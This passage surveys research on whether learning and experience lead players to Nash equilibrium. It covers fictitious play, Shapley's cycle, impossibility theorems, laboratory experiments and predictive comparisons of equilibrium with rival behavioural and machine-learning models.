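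The sports studies also don't test the strangest prediction of mixed equilibrium, that a change in a player's own payoffs changes only the opponent's frequencies. Testing it requires knowing the payoffs and changing them, and a researcher can do neither in a real match. Goeree and Holt did both in a matching pennies experiment, and nearly all their row players went for the larger prize, but they chose only once, without feedback. The tennis data can't show whether professionals would have resisted the larger prize, so they give little support to a forecast that heavier fines won't change the rate of cheating.

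## Does repeated play lead to equilibrium?

Tennis players come close to equilibrium after years of practice, though hardly any of them have calculated it. This fits Nash's mass-action interpretation, in which people can reach equilibrium through experience without reasoning it out. The economist David Levine argues in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* that players with wrong expectations can discover the mistake and change, so learning stops only when everyone's expectations are right, which is a Nash equilibrium.

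The argument shows where play would settle if it settled, but not that it will settle. It also doesn't rule out empty threats, since a newcomer who fears a price war stays out and never learns that the incumbent would have shared the market.

### Fictitious play

The oldest model of this kind of learning is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed at RAND in 1949. It has three steps:

1. Before each round, a player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action so far.
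2. The player assumes that the opponent will choose with those frequencies in the next round.
3. The player chooses a best response to them, and the count continues.

If the frequencies settle down, they form a Nash equilibrium, because players keep using only actions that are best responses to the other side's frequencies. Theorists have proved that the frequencies approach equilibrium in two-person zero-sum games and in games with two players and two actions each, although convergence may be very slow. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found zero-sum games with n actions in which the distance from equilibrium may shrink only as fast as t^(−1/n), where t is the number of rounds. With ten actions, halving the distance would then take about a thousand times as many rounds. If a zero-sum game has many equilibria, the frequencies may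 also drift among them forever, as Moon (2026) proved for a class of such games.

In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a game in which fictitious play never converges. Ann earns 1 if she and Bob choose the same number. Bob earns 1 if his number is one below hers, with 3 counting as one below 1:

| | Bob: 1 | Bob: 2 | Bob: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
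| **Ann: 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both choose each number a third of the time. Suppose instead that both start with 1, and that a player who is indifferent repeats their last choice. Bob sees that Ann chose 1 and moves to 3. Ann stays at 1 until Bob's 3s outnumber his 1s, and then moves to 3 herself. Bob stays at 3 until Ann's 3s outnumber her 1s, and then moves to 2. They keep going around the same circle:

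| Ann's and Bob's choices | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds in a row** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 | 29 |

Each run has to outweigh a longer history than the one before, so the runs keep growing, eventually by a factor of about 1.47 each time. The share of rounds in which Ann has chosen any given number swings forever between about 13 and 59 percent. In every round one player or the other earns 1, and in the long run each averages at least 0.4, more than the third they would average in equilibrium.

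Shapley showed that the cycle doesn't depend on these exact payoffs or on how players break ties. It does depend on where they start. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) let players begin with random mixtures instead of a single action, and play reached equilibrium about a third of the time. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, found that fictitious play can also fail when players want to coordinate. Players who gradually forget the past and occasionally choose at random do coordinate in the long run.

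A real player in Ann's position would surely notice that Bob had chosen 3 forty times in a row, and would stop treating his choices as draws from a fixed mixture. This raises the question of whether more sophisticated learners would reach equilibrium.

### Can rational players learn to predict each other?

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows that repeated play can lead to equilibrium in games that repeat without end. Each player starts with beliefs about the opponents' strategies for the whole repeated game, updates them by the rules of probability, and plays a best response to them. Players need to know only their own payoffs, but their beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. The players then come to predict each other accurately and eventually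 play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

That isn't the same as an equilibrium of a single round. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma between patient players, steady cooperation can also be an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict that prisoners will learn to confess. Sandroni and Werlang's *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* showed that for games with a long but finite horizon, the condition doesn't guarantee even approximate equilibrium.

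The economist John Nachbar objected that the grain of truth is hard to obtain. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, and neither knows exactly how much the other values winning with heads or with tails. Each thinks the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. After any number of rounds, Ann's estimate of that probability will almost never make heads and tails equally good for her, so she picks one of them with certainty, and Bob does the same. Each believes the other is randomizing when neither is, so each player's beliefs rule out the other's actual play.

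Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that no other beliefs would help. In their example, the loser at matching pennies buys the winner a treat, such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fell. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. For players who care only about the current round, the argument goes like this:

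1. If A is nearly sure that B will show tails, A shows tails to match. If B predicts well, B foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong.
2. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomizes.
3. A rational player randomizes only when exactly indifferent. The players' tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, while the history so far allows only finitely many predictions, so the chance of an exact tie is zero.
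4. In every round, then, at least one player is predicting badly.

The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead and any learning rule based on observed actions. It applies to two-person zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, after each payoff is changed by a small random amount that only the player receiving it sees. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other's behavior, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

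The result depends on private payoffs, so it isn't about games of complete information. But real players seldom know each other's payoffs exactly, and the random changes can be arbitrarily small. Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer may predict play better than the players do. Under fictitious play in matching pennies, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, even though neither player ever randomizes.

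### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

Without assuming that players are rational, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule for adjusting play leads to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Nearly every realistic account of learning has this property, including fictitious play.

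One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three players in a circle, each choosing between two actions and wanting to differ from the next player. In equilibrium, everyone chooses each action half the time. If players 2 and 3 do this but player 1 chooses the first action 55 percent of the time, player 1 is indifferent because player 2 is at one half. Player 3 isn't indifferent, but if player 3's payoffs were slightly different, this position would be the equilibrium. A rule that leads to equilibrium in that second game must keep player 1 at 55 percent there. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so the rule must also keep player 1 at 55 percent in the first. The same argument applies to the other two players. Nobody corrects their own departure from one half, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that play then moves away from the equilibrium from some nearby starting points.

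The negative result has exceptions in special families of games, such as two-person zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. Some uncoupled rules always lead to correlated equilibrium. The negative result covers smooth, deterministic rules in which only the current position matters, and relaxing those conditions can change the outcome. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), a player repeats an action if it was a best response and nobody changed actions between the last two rounds. Otherwise, the player chooses at random. Once the group plays a pure equilibrium twice in a row, it stays there. Remembering only one round isn't enough in general.

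This is more like blind search than learning. In a game with ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, players would need something like a million rounds to find it. A cleverer rule wouldn't always help, because *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, in the worst case, the number of rounds any uncoupled rule needs even to get near an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. According to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), for any game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player mixes over all their actions, some rule with extra memory converges to it when play starts nearby, but each such rule fails in some other game.

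### Equilibria that are hard to find

Computer scientists have also challenged the idea that players will eventually reach equilibrium. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds it quickly when the problem is large. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games. If players always reached equilibrium after a modest number of easy steps, a computer could imitate them and solve every problem in the class quickly.

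This is a worst-case result about large games. A computer can solve a game with three actions per player instantly, and linear programming can solve even large two-person zero-sum games quickly (*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, 2018). The result therefore matters little for laboratory games, and more for claims that a whole economy has reached equilibrium.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022; journal article 2023) considers rules in which the players' current mixed strategies fully determine their next ones, without memory or chance. It proves that in some games no such rule leads to equilibrium from every starting point, however much computing time is available. Unlike Hart and Mas-Colell's result, this one holds even if the rule uses everybody's payoffs. The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed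 loop. Drawing every starting point smoothly onto that loop would be like sliding a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it, which is impossible. A version of the result holds for a range of games close to this one and for approximate equilibria, including those in which players could gain up to about 9 percent of the payoff range by switching strategies.

Two of the same researchers have since narrowed the claim. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that the exact result relies on a demanding definition of convergence and on a game with coincidences among its payoffs that almost no game has. In ordinary games, a rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it succeeds, but players can't follow it unless they already know where that equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues conjecture, though nobody has proved,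 that no rule whose steps are easy to compute works in every game unless the problems in PPAD are easy to solve.

### Where experience brings players to equilibrium

These theorems rule out a guarantee that repeated play reaches equilibrium in every game, but leave open what happens in any particular one. Levine thinks play in laboratory experiments fits equilibrium well once subjects have had time to learn. In the guessing game, a less precise example than Levine's own, choices fall toward 0 when players see the results of each round.

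In an experiment published by Roth and colleagues in 1991, nine buyers bid in multiples of five cents for an object worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller, who could accept the highest bid. If the highest bid is below $9.90, any buyer can gain by bidding five cents more, so in equilibrium the price is $9.95 or $10 and the buyers earn almost nothing. The price reached that level in every group by the seventh auction. Responders in the ultimatum game often reject splits this lopsided, but a buyer who resents the split here can't prevent it, because another buyer will pay that price.

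Levine also describes a market with five firms that Angela Sutan and Marc Willinger tested in 2004. The firms must decide how much to produce before they know the price. In the simplest model of learning, each firm expects the last price to repeat, and the market swings between gluts with a price of 0 and shortages with a price of 100. In the experiment, prices settled within about ten rounds into a narrow band a little above 60, the price at which supply equals demand if firms ignore their own influence on the market. Levine calculates that when firms allow for that influence, the equilibrium price is 65, close to the observed prices. The subjects evidently learned better than the simplest model predicts.

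The third example is a voting experiment by Levine and Thomas Palfrey. Students were divided into two teams of unequal size, with 3 to 51 voters in total, and each learned privately what it would cost them to vote. Each member of the winning team got 37 cents. The students couldn't be expected to calculate the equilibrium, which took a computer, but each took part in fifty elections. Equilibrium predicted very closely how often an election would be tied or decided by one vote, and how often the smaller team would win. Levine and Palfrey estimated nothing from the data, so the predictions could easily have failed. However, the predictions are about totals, in which one voter's mistakes can cancel another's.

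Levine's case for rush-hour traffic is weaker. It rests on the observation that side streets never got Levine to work any faster.

### Cycles, and how people learn

Whether people ever behave as in Shapley's cycle depends on how they learn, and there are two main accounts of this. A reinforcement learner repeats actions that have earned high payoffs and needn't understand the game. A belief learner, as in fictitious play, uses the opponent's past choices to work out what every action would have earned. If Ann plays rock and loses to paper, reinforcement learning makes her less likely to play rock, while belief learning also makes her more likely to play scissors, which she didn't try.

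Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined the two in 1999. In their model each action j has a score A_j, and players choose actions with higher scores more often. After each round the score becomes

A_j(t) = [φ · N(t−1) · A_j(t−1) + w_j · π_j] / N(t), with N(t) = ρ · N(t−1) + 1.

Here π_j is the payoff the action earned or would have earned, and φ and ρ set how quickly past experience loses weight. The weight w_j is 1 for the action the player took and δ for the others. If δ is 0, players learn only from the payoffs of the actions they took. If δ is 1 and φ equals ρ, they are belief learners. Camerer and Ho's estimates of δ were mostly around one half, so neither of these extremes fitted well.

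Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, looked for cycles in two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, Dumb. Dumb earns 90 against any of the other three and 0 against itself, and the others earn 20 against it. A loss pays 0 in both versions. In the first version a tie pays 60 and a win 150, and in the second a tie pays 90 and a win 120. In both, the equilibrium is to play Dumb half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. But if players learn by fictitious play with more weight on recent rounds, they approach the equilibrium only in the first version. In the second they end up abandoning Dumb and cycling through rock, paper and scissors, because the counter to whichever action has been common lately pays more than Dumb.

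The experimenters ran each version at low stakes and at stakes two and a half times as high. Nash equilibrium implies the same play in all four conditions, and quantal response equilibrium implies that higher stakes bring play closer to Nash. Instead, play was furthest from equilibrium, and Dumb least common, in the second version at high stakes. Learning theory had predicted this, though the frequency of Dumb was still far above the zero that the theory predicts in its extreme case.

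Averages can also conceal cycles in play. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports an experiment in which fixed pairs played games of Shapley's type. Average play was close to equilibrium in every condition, even though the choices showed strong cycles. Hopkins (2008) and two co-authors explain that the average over a cycle is often close to the equilibrium, which makes play appear to converge. A study that reports only overall frequencies, as in O'Neill's card game, can't show whether play converged or cycled.

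### When mistakes stay cheap

In the traveler's dilemma, by contrast, play can settle far from the equilibrium, which is the minimum claim. Monica Capra, Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Holt had people play it for ten rounds in 1999, with changing partners and claims between 80 and 200 cents. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), a teaching page from the University of Virginia, reports that claims could stay far from the equilibrium when the penalty was low and converged to it when the penalty was high. In the later rounds, claims averaged about 195 cents with a penalty of 5 cents, and were within a few cents of the minimum with penalties of 50 and 80 cents.

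Players learn little from experience when the penalty is small because, as in the one-shot game, claiming too much costs them little. Against opponents who claim 195, a player who claims 200 earns only 9 cents less than one who claims 194. A perfect learner would still lower their claim by a cent or so at a time, but a few careless or hopeful high claims are enough to stop the decline.

The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, because each player gains by defecting one round before the other does. Experimenters test whether people learn to defect from the start, as backward induction requires, by having them play the whole game many times with new partners. In Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker's 1986 experiment with ten-round games, subjects first learned to cooperate until near the end, then began to defect earlier and earlier. In 2018 Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette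 and Sevgi Yuksel reanalyzed earlier experiments and ran their own. They found that once players had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier with experience under every set of payoffs they studied, though the pace varied a lot and could be very slow.

Play may also stop moving toward equilibrium. Andrew Mao, Lili Dworkin, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round prisoner's dilemma games each over twenty weekdays, far more than in an ordinary experiment. For several days players defected earlier and earlier in each game, but the timing stabilized after about a week. Roughly 40 percent of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, even though it cost them money. As long as there are enough such players, the others gain little by defecting sooner.

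Players can fall short of equilibrium even when they have nothing to learn about their opponent. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer, and told them that it would cooperate until they defected and then defect for the rest of the game. The students didn't have to guess what their opponent would do, and they had no other person's payoff to consider. Only 1 to 3 percent of them made the payoff-maximizing choice every time, and 3 to 8 percent made it at least 95 percent of the time.

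## How well equilibrium predicts compared with other models

Departures from equilibrium are easy to find, but a theory that is often wrong may still predict better than other models. Testing this requires many games, at least one rival model and a way to score each prediction, and the choice of score can change which model ranks best.

### Scoring a prediction

In one game from the experiments by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, the row player has a dominant strategy and the column player's best response to it is Left. In the only equilibrium, every column player therefore chooses Left. In fact 64 percent did, and 36 percent chose Right. The cognitive hierarchy model, according to Camerer and colleagues, predicts 55 percent for Left. Equilibrium, that model and a coin toss score as follows:

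| | Nash | Coin toss | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast for Left** | 100% | 50% | 55% |
| **Names the most common choice** | Yes | Half the time | Yes |
| **Squared error** | 0.130 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| **Log-likelihood per choice** | −∞ | −0.69 | −0.67 |

The squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed share. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities a model gave to the choices people made. Researchers usually take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and a log-likelihood closer to zero is better.

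Likelihood penalizes pure-strategy predictions severely. Equilibrium gives Right a probability of zero here, so a single player who chooses Right makes the likelihood zero, however many others choose Left. To get a usable score, the analyst has to add some noise. Camerer and colleagues gave every non-equilibrium strategy a probability of 0.0001, which raises the log-likelihood score in this game from minus infinity to −3.32. A probability of 0.1 would have raised it to −0.90. The theory doesn't specify either probability, so the score of a pure equilibrium depends heavily on how much noise the analyst allows. Squared error avoids this problem, but even by that measure equilibrium does worse here than predicting that Left and Right are equally likely.

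Completeness puts such scores on a common scale. If E stands for a model's average error, then

completeness = (E of random guessing − E of the model) / (E of random guessing − E of the best available prediction).

Completeness is 0 percent for random guessing and 100 percent for the benchmark. Some researchers use perfect prediction as the benchmark and others use a machine-learning model trained on the same kind of data, so completeness figures aren't directly comparable across studies. The models that compete with equilibrium also have adjustable parameters, which can fit noise in the data. The fair test is to estimate those parameters on some games and predict play in others.

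### Five sets of experiments

Camerer and colleagues did this with five data sets. They estimated τ, the average number of thinking steps, from four of the sets and used it to predict the fifth. The table gives the typical error of each theory in percentage points (the square root of its mean squared error):

| Data set | Nash | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Stahl and Wilson's matrix games** | 30 | 20 |
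| **Cooper and van Huyck's matrix games** | 45 | 18 |
| **Costa-Gomes and colleagues' matrix games** | 37 | 15 |
| **22 games with mixed equilibria** | 20 | 15 |
| **Market entry games** | 7 | 7 |

The gap in Cooper and van Huyck's games looks even larger by log-likelihood, −5,422 against −956, but much of that comes from the penalty of 0.0001. The two theories tie on both measures in the entry games.

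In an entry game, 12 players simultaneously decide whether to enter a market with room for fewer than 12. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and nothing otherwise, while staying out pays 0.5. Equilibrium predicts that about as many players will enter as there is room for, and they do, without communication or practice. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote of his own pilot experiments that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic." However, more players than predicted enter small markets, and fewer than predicted enter large ones.

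Mixed equilibria also do better than pure ones on average, but some of them fail. Camerer and colleagues describe this zero-sum game from a 2001 experiment by Ken Binmore and two co-authors:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In equilibrium, Row chooses Bottom two thirds of the time, because Column chooses Right two thirds of the time. Column players chose Right 83 percent of the time, but row players chose Bottom, which can never earn them anything, only 28 percent of the time. The cognitive hierarchy model predicted 84 percent for Right and 50 percent for Bottom, so it was also far off for Row.

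The cognitive hierarchy model also fails in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where many players chose the equilibrium action although no number of thinking steps leads to it. The model fit these games best with τ set to zero, which treats every player as guessing. Camerer and colleagues left the three games out when they estimated a common τ for that data set, which makes the model look more dependable than it was.

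In 2017 James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown published a larger comparison, pooling roughly 140 games that people had played once. In 2019 they showed that a model combining the cognitive hierarchy with quantal response errors predicts substantially better if level-0 players follow simple rules instead of choosing at random. Examples of these rules are picking the action with the highest possible payoff and picking the action that could lead to the most equal payoffs.

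GameNet is a neural network that learns its own version of level 0 from data. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) describe it as the state of the art for games that people play once. They built a similar network that can't reason about the opponent, and on its own it predicted much worse than GameNet. When they added higher-level players who respond to its predictions, it did as well as GameNet. So an accurate model of play in these games needs some players who reason about their opponents, even if few of them reason as far as equilibrium requires.

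### Predicting the most common choice

Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, set an easier task. In games with three actions per player, each theory had only to name the action that most row players would choose, so equilibrium paid no special penalty for being certain. If a game had several pure equilibria, the equilibrium rule picked at random among the actions that belonged to one. The table shows how often each rule named the right action:

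| | 86 laboratory games | 200 random games | 200 designed games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random guess** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **Nash** | 42% | 57% | 43% |
| **Level-1** | 72% | 87% | 36% |
| **Level-1 with risk aversion** | 79% | 92% | 38% |

Equilibrium predicted play hardly better than guessing in the laboratory games, while the level-1 rule, which ignores the opponent's payoffs, was right in 72 percent of them. Fudenberg and Liang improved that rule after using a machine-learning algorithm to find nine games where the rule failed. In one of these, the level-1 action paid 48 on average against random play, with payoffs from 11 to 91. More people chose an action that paid 42 on average, with payoffs from 28 to 51. Adding risk aversion to the level-1 rule raised its score to 79 percent.

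The level-1 rule did even better when a computer picked the payoffs at random, partly because random games tend to be strategically simple. More of them have an action that is never worth choosing, and fewer have several equilibria. Fudenberg and Liang then looked for games that would defeat their own improved rule. They trained an algorithm to predict how often people would choose the level-1 action, discarded random games where it predicted more than half, and had online workers play the 200 that remained. In a typical one, both players face the same choices, so a single table of a player's own payoffs describes the whole game:

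| Own choice | Other picks A | Other picks B | Other picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90 | 30 | 45 |
| **B** | 80 | 55 | 37 |
| **C** | 30 | 5 | 70 |

Against random play, B earns 57 on average and A earns 55, so a level-1 player chooses B. But the game has three pure equilibria, one for each action, and the one where both choose A gives both players the highest payoff. In the designed games, a rule that always picked the payoff-dominant equilibrium was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the level-1 rule with risk aversion.

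Payoff dominance predicted badly in the stag hunts of Dal Bó and colleagues. It may do better here because, at least in this example, aiming for the best equilibrium sacrifices almost no payoff even if the other player chooses at random. Across all three sets of games combined, the payoff-dominant rule was right 56 percent of the time and the level-1 rule with risk aversion 68 percent. A model that predicted which rule would work better in each game, and then used that rule, did better than either.

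Fudenberg and Liang also paid untrained online workers to guess the most common action. The workers' most popular guess was right more often than either rule's prediction.

### The dispute over twelve games

These comparisons mostly test first choices. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, tested play that has had time to settle. They used 12 games with two actions per player and only a mixed equilibrium. Groups of four row players and four column players met at random for 200 rounds, and 108 groups took part. Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium with quantal response equilibrium and three less familiar theories:

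- In *action-sampling equilibrium*, each player recalls seven of the other side's choices and picks the best response to them.
- In *payoff-sampling equilibrium*, each player recalls six payoffs from each of their own actions and picks the action with the higher total.
- In *impulse balance equilibrium*, a player who would have earned more from the other action feels a pull toward it, proportional to the missed payoff. Losses count double, and play settles where the pulls in both directions are equal.

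Action sampling shows how much a small change in assumptions can matter. In the first game, Up is the row player's better action only if the chance of Left is above 10/11, and Left is the column player's better action only if the chance of Up is below 1/11. The Nash equilibrium is therefore 9 percent for Up and 91 percent for Left. But a row player who recalls seven choices will pick Up only if all seven were Left, and a column player will pick Left only if none of the seven was Up. If p is the chance of Up and q the chance of Left, then

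p = q⁷ and q = (1 − p)⁷,

which gives 6 percent for Up and 66 percent for Left. The players actually chose Up 8 percent of the time and Left 69 percent. Nash equilibrium was almost exactly right about the row players and 22 points off about the column players.

Nash equilibrium did much better in the sixth game, where it predicted 45 and 64 percent and the players chose 45 and 60 percent. That game's equilibrium is near the middle, where all the theories make similar predictions. Nash did worst in the games with lopsided equilibria, where rival theories are easiest to tell apart.

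Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, then payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and, last, Nash. Christoph Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) found errors in their calculations and reported them in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*. With the errors corrected, Nash was still clearly the worst, but the other four theories did about equally well. They also reanalyzed other experiments and argued that impulse balance did well because it counted losses double, since quantal response and the two sampling theories beat it when they also counted losses double.

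Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games: Reply*, accepted the corrections and agreed that all four alternative models (quantal response, the two sampling theories and impulse balance) beat Nash. They still held that both sampling theories were better than quantal response over the 12 games, but admitted that the tests didn't distinguish strongly among the four alternatives. They also found that counting losses double made the sampling theories and Nash fit their own data worse, so it couldn't fully explain the success of impulse balance.

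They also objected to theories whose parameters must be estimated from the data. Across the data sets that Brunner, Camerer and Goeree used, the best sample size for action sampling ranged from 1 to 12, and the best precision for quantal response from 0 to 3.62. A parameter that varies this much can't be a constant of human psychology, and a theory that needs a new value for each experiment doesn't really predict the next one. Impulse balance needs no such estimate, and Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2014) later tested a version of it against Nash in 26 games with three actions per player, in *Generalized impulse balance*.

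The newest work on the twelve games has the same problem. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) fit the data better than ordinary quantal response does by letting the two players' errors depend on each other. But they fit four parameters per game to the frequencies of its four outcomes, so the close fit is unsurprising and doesn't show how well the theory would predict play in a new game.

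### More than two thousand games

Researchers chose most of the older games to make a point, so a theory's average score may depend on which games they chose. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) avoided this by having a computer generate games with two actions per player. They sorted the games by how each player ranked the possible payoffs and sampled from nearly every type. That gave 1,208 games, or 2,416 counting each player's side separately. In total, 4,673 online workers in the United States each played 20 different games, producing 93,460 choices.

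A neural network trained on the payoffs and choices served as the benchmark for completeness. Nash equilibrium scored 22 percent. A level-1 model with risk aversion and quantal response errors, whose settings are the same in every game, scored 82 percent.

Zhu and colleagues then let a neural network adjust these settings to each game. When the network set the amount of error, players' beliefs about the opponent's errors, and the mixture of thinking levels, the model reached 97 percent. A model that flexible was bound to come near the benchmark, but a model that fixed everyone at two steps of thinking and varied only the two error settings still reached 96 percent. The simpler models therefore fell short mostly because people choose more erratically in some games than in others.

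To find out which games those were, Zhu and colleagues looked for features associated with larger errors and combined them into an index of complexity. The features included how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium takes and how hard it is to compare the two actions' payoffs. In a second experiment, with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less sure of their choices when the index was higher. The index's correlation with each was only about 0.24, so it captures a small part of what makes a game difficult.

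The 22 percent figure comes from a narrow setting. Every game had two actions per player, payoffs that were always gains, and at least one pure equilibrium, so the experiment left out games like matching pennies. Players learned no results until the end, so they could not approach equilibrium through experience. They could win at most 50 cents and spent about half a minute on each game. People with more at stake might reason further, although newspaper readers with airline tickets to win still guessed well above zero in the guessing game. The study supports a strong conclusion only about people's first, quick choices in simple games.

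### Simulated players

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, compared equilibrium's predictions with those of a language model, which uses no formula for behavior. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to play as people who reason to different depths. They chose the mixture of instructions that best matched fewer than 200 human choices in the 11–20 game, and checked it on variants of that game. Months later they defined 883,320 new games by changing the range of amounts, the bonus and other rules. They drew 1,500 of these at random and had 4,500 people each play one.

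In the average game, the simulated players assigned people's actual choices 1.38 times the probability that the symmetric Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times the probability that the cognitive hierarchy model did. If equilibrium assigned an action a 20 percent chance, a ratio of 1.38 would mean that the simulated players assigned it about 28 percent.

The smaller ratio for Nash suggests that it did at least as well here as the cognitive hierarchy model, unlike in most of the earlier comparisons. But both ratios measure distance from the simulated players, so they don't test the two theories directly against each other, and the difference between the ratios is too small to conclude that equilibrium did better.

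The type of game may explain why equilibrium wasn't far behind. In the original 11–20 game, the symmetric equilibrium spreads its probability over the six amounts from 15 to 20, which include the amounts most people ask for. It therefore avoids the heavy penalty that a likelihood score imposes for predicting a single amount when many players choose others. Many of the new games also had a dominant strategy, which players can find without predicting what others will do.

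### When mistakes spread

A pricing experiment by Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran, which Camerer and colleagues reanalyzed, helps explain why equilibrium predicts play well in some games and badly in others. Players in groups of four each chose a price from 1 to 30. In one version, a player earned more by pricing high when the others priced low, and in the other, by matching the others' prices. The equilibrium was the same in both versions, a price of 11 or 14 depending on the player's costs.

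The median prices were exactly 11 and 14 when it paid to differ from the others, and 21 and 22.5 when it paid to match them. Players saw their payoffs in money that they had to correct for the general level of prices, and the uncorrected figures could mislead them. If some players mistakenly price too high, others who want to match them have a reason to price high too, whereas players who want to differ respond by pricing low, which pulls the average back. Misjudging the others also cost players much more when they wanted to differ, so they had more reason to judge them correctly.

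With τ at 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts the median exactly in three of the four cases. In the other, it predicts 26 when the median was 22.5. The model needed the extra assumption that one-step players expect the others' random prices to move together.

Entry games resemble the version where it pays to differ, because a player who expects many others to enter stays out. In these games, equilibrium predicts as well as the competing model. The guessing game and the traveler's dilemma resemble the matching version, because a player who expects high numbers should choose a high number too. In those two games, a few people who stop reasoning early can keep everyone else far from equilibrium, including the players who have worked it out.

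## The arguments over advising one party to play an equilibrium strategy

Advice that only one player hears doesn't change how the others play, so its value depends on what they would have done anyway, which equilibrium often predicts badly. An equilibrium strategy could still be good advice if it does well against people who don't play their part of the equilibrium, or if it protects a player who has no idea what the others will do. Some theorists also think a rational player has no better forecast than equilibrium.

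### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treated a game as an ordinary decision under uncertainty. The player assigns a probability P(b) to each thing b that the others might do, and chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

Σ_b P(b) · u(a, b)

Expected utility theory doesn't include a method for finding the probabilities. Whether the opponents are rational, what they want and what they think of the player are questions of fact. Kadane and Larkey advised using all the available evidence, including how people have behaved before. Two players who both follow this advice may have mistaken expectations and choose strategies that don't form an equilibrium, but neither has made an error of logic.

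On this view, some of game theory's main distinctions matter little, such as whether a game has two players or ten and whether it is zero-sum. Whether people play the game once or many times matters more, presumably because repetition gives a player evidence about the opponents and gives them a chance to react.

Harsanyi replied in the same journal, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), that solution concepts such as equilibrium describe what it means to act rationally when all the players expect each other to act rationally. Harsanyi argued that rejecting these concepts throws away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even if they don't expect complete rationality.

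The first half of this reply assumes that the adviser has the information in question. People who meet a game for the first time often aren't rational in Harsanyi's sense, and an adviser who knows this isn't discarding any information. The information is also less useful for forecasting than Harsanyi implied. In the matching pennies game with the 320-cent payoff, common knowledge of rationality rules out none of the four actions, so it is compatible with any forecast. Deriving equilibrium also requires Harsanyi's principle that people with the same information should hold the same probabilities. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, describes the conflict between subjective probability theory, which allows any beliefs that are consistent with one another, and game theory, in which the equilibrium conditions determine the beliefs.

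The second half is more persuasive. Equilibrium predicts play in entry games well, for example, and an adviser with no data on such a game could reasonably start from it.

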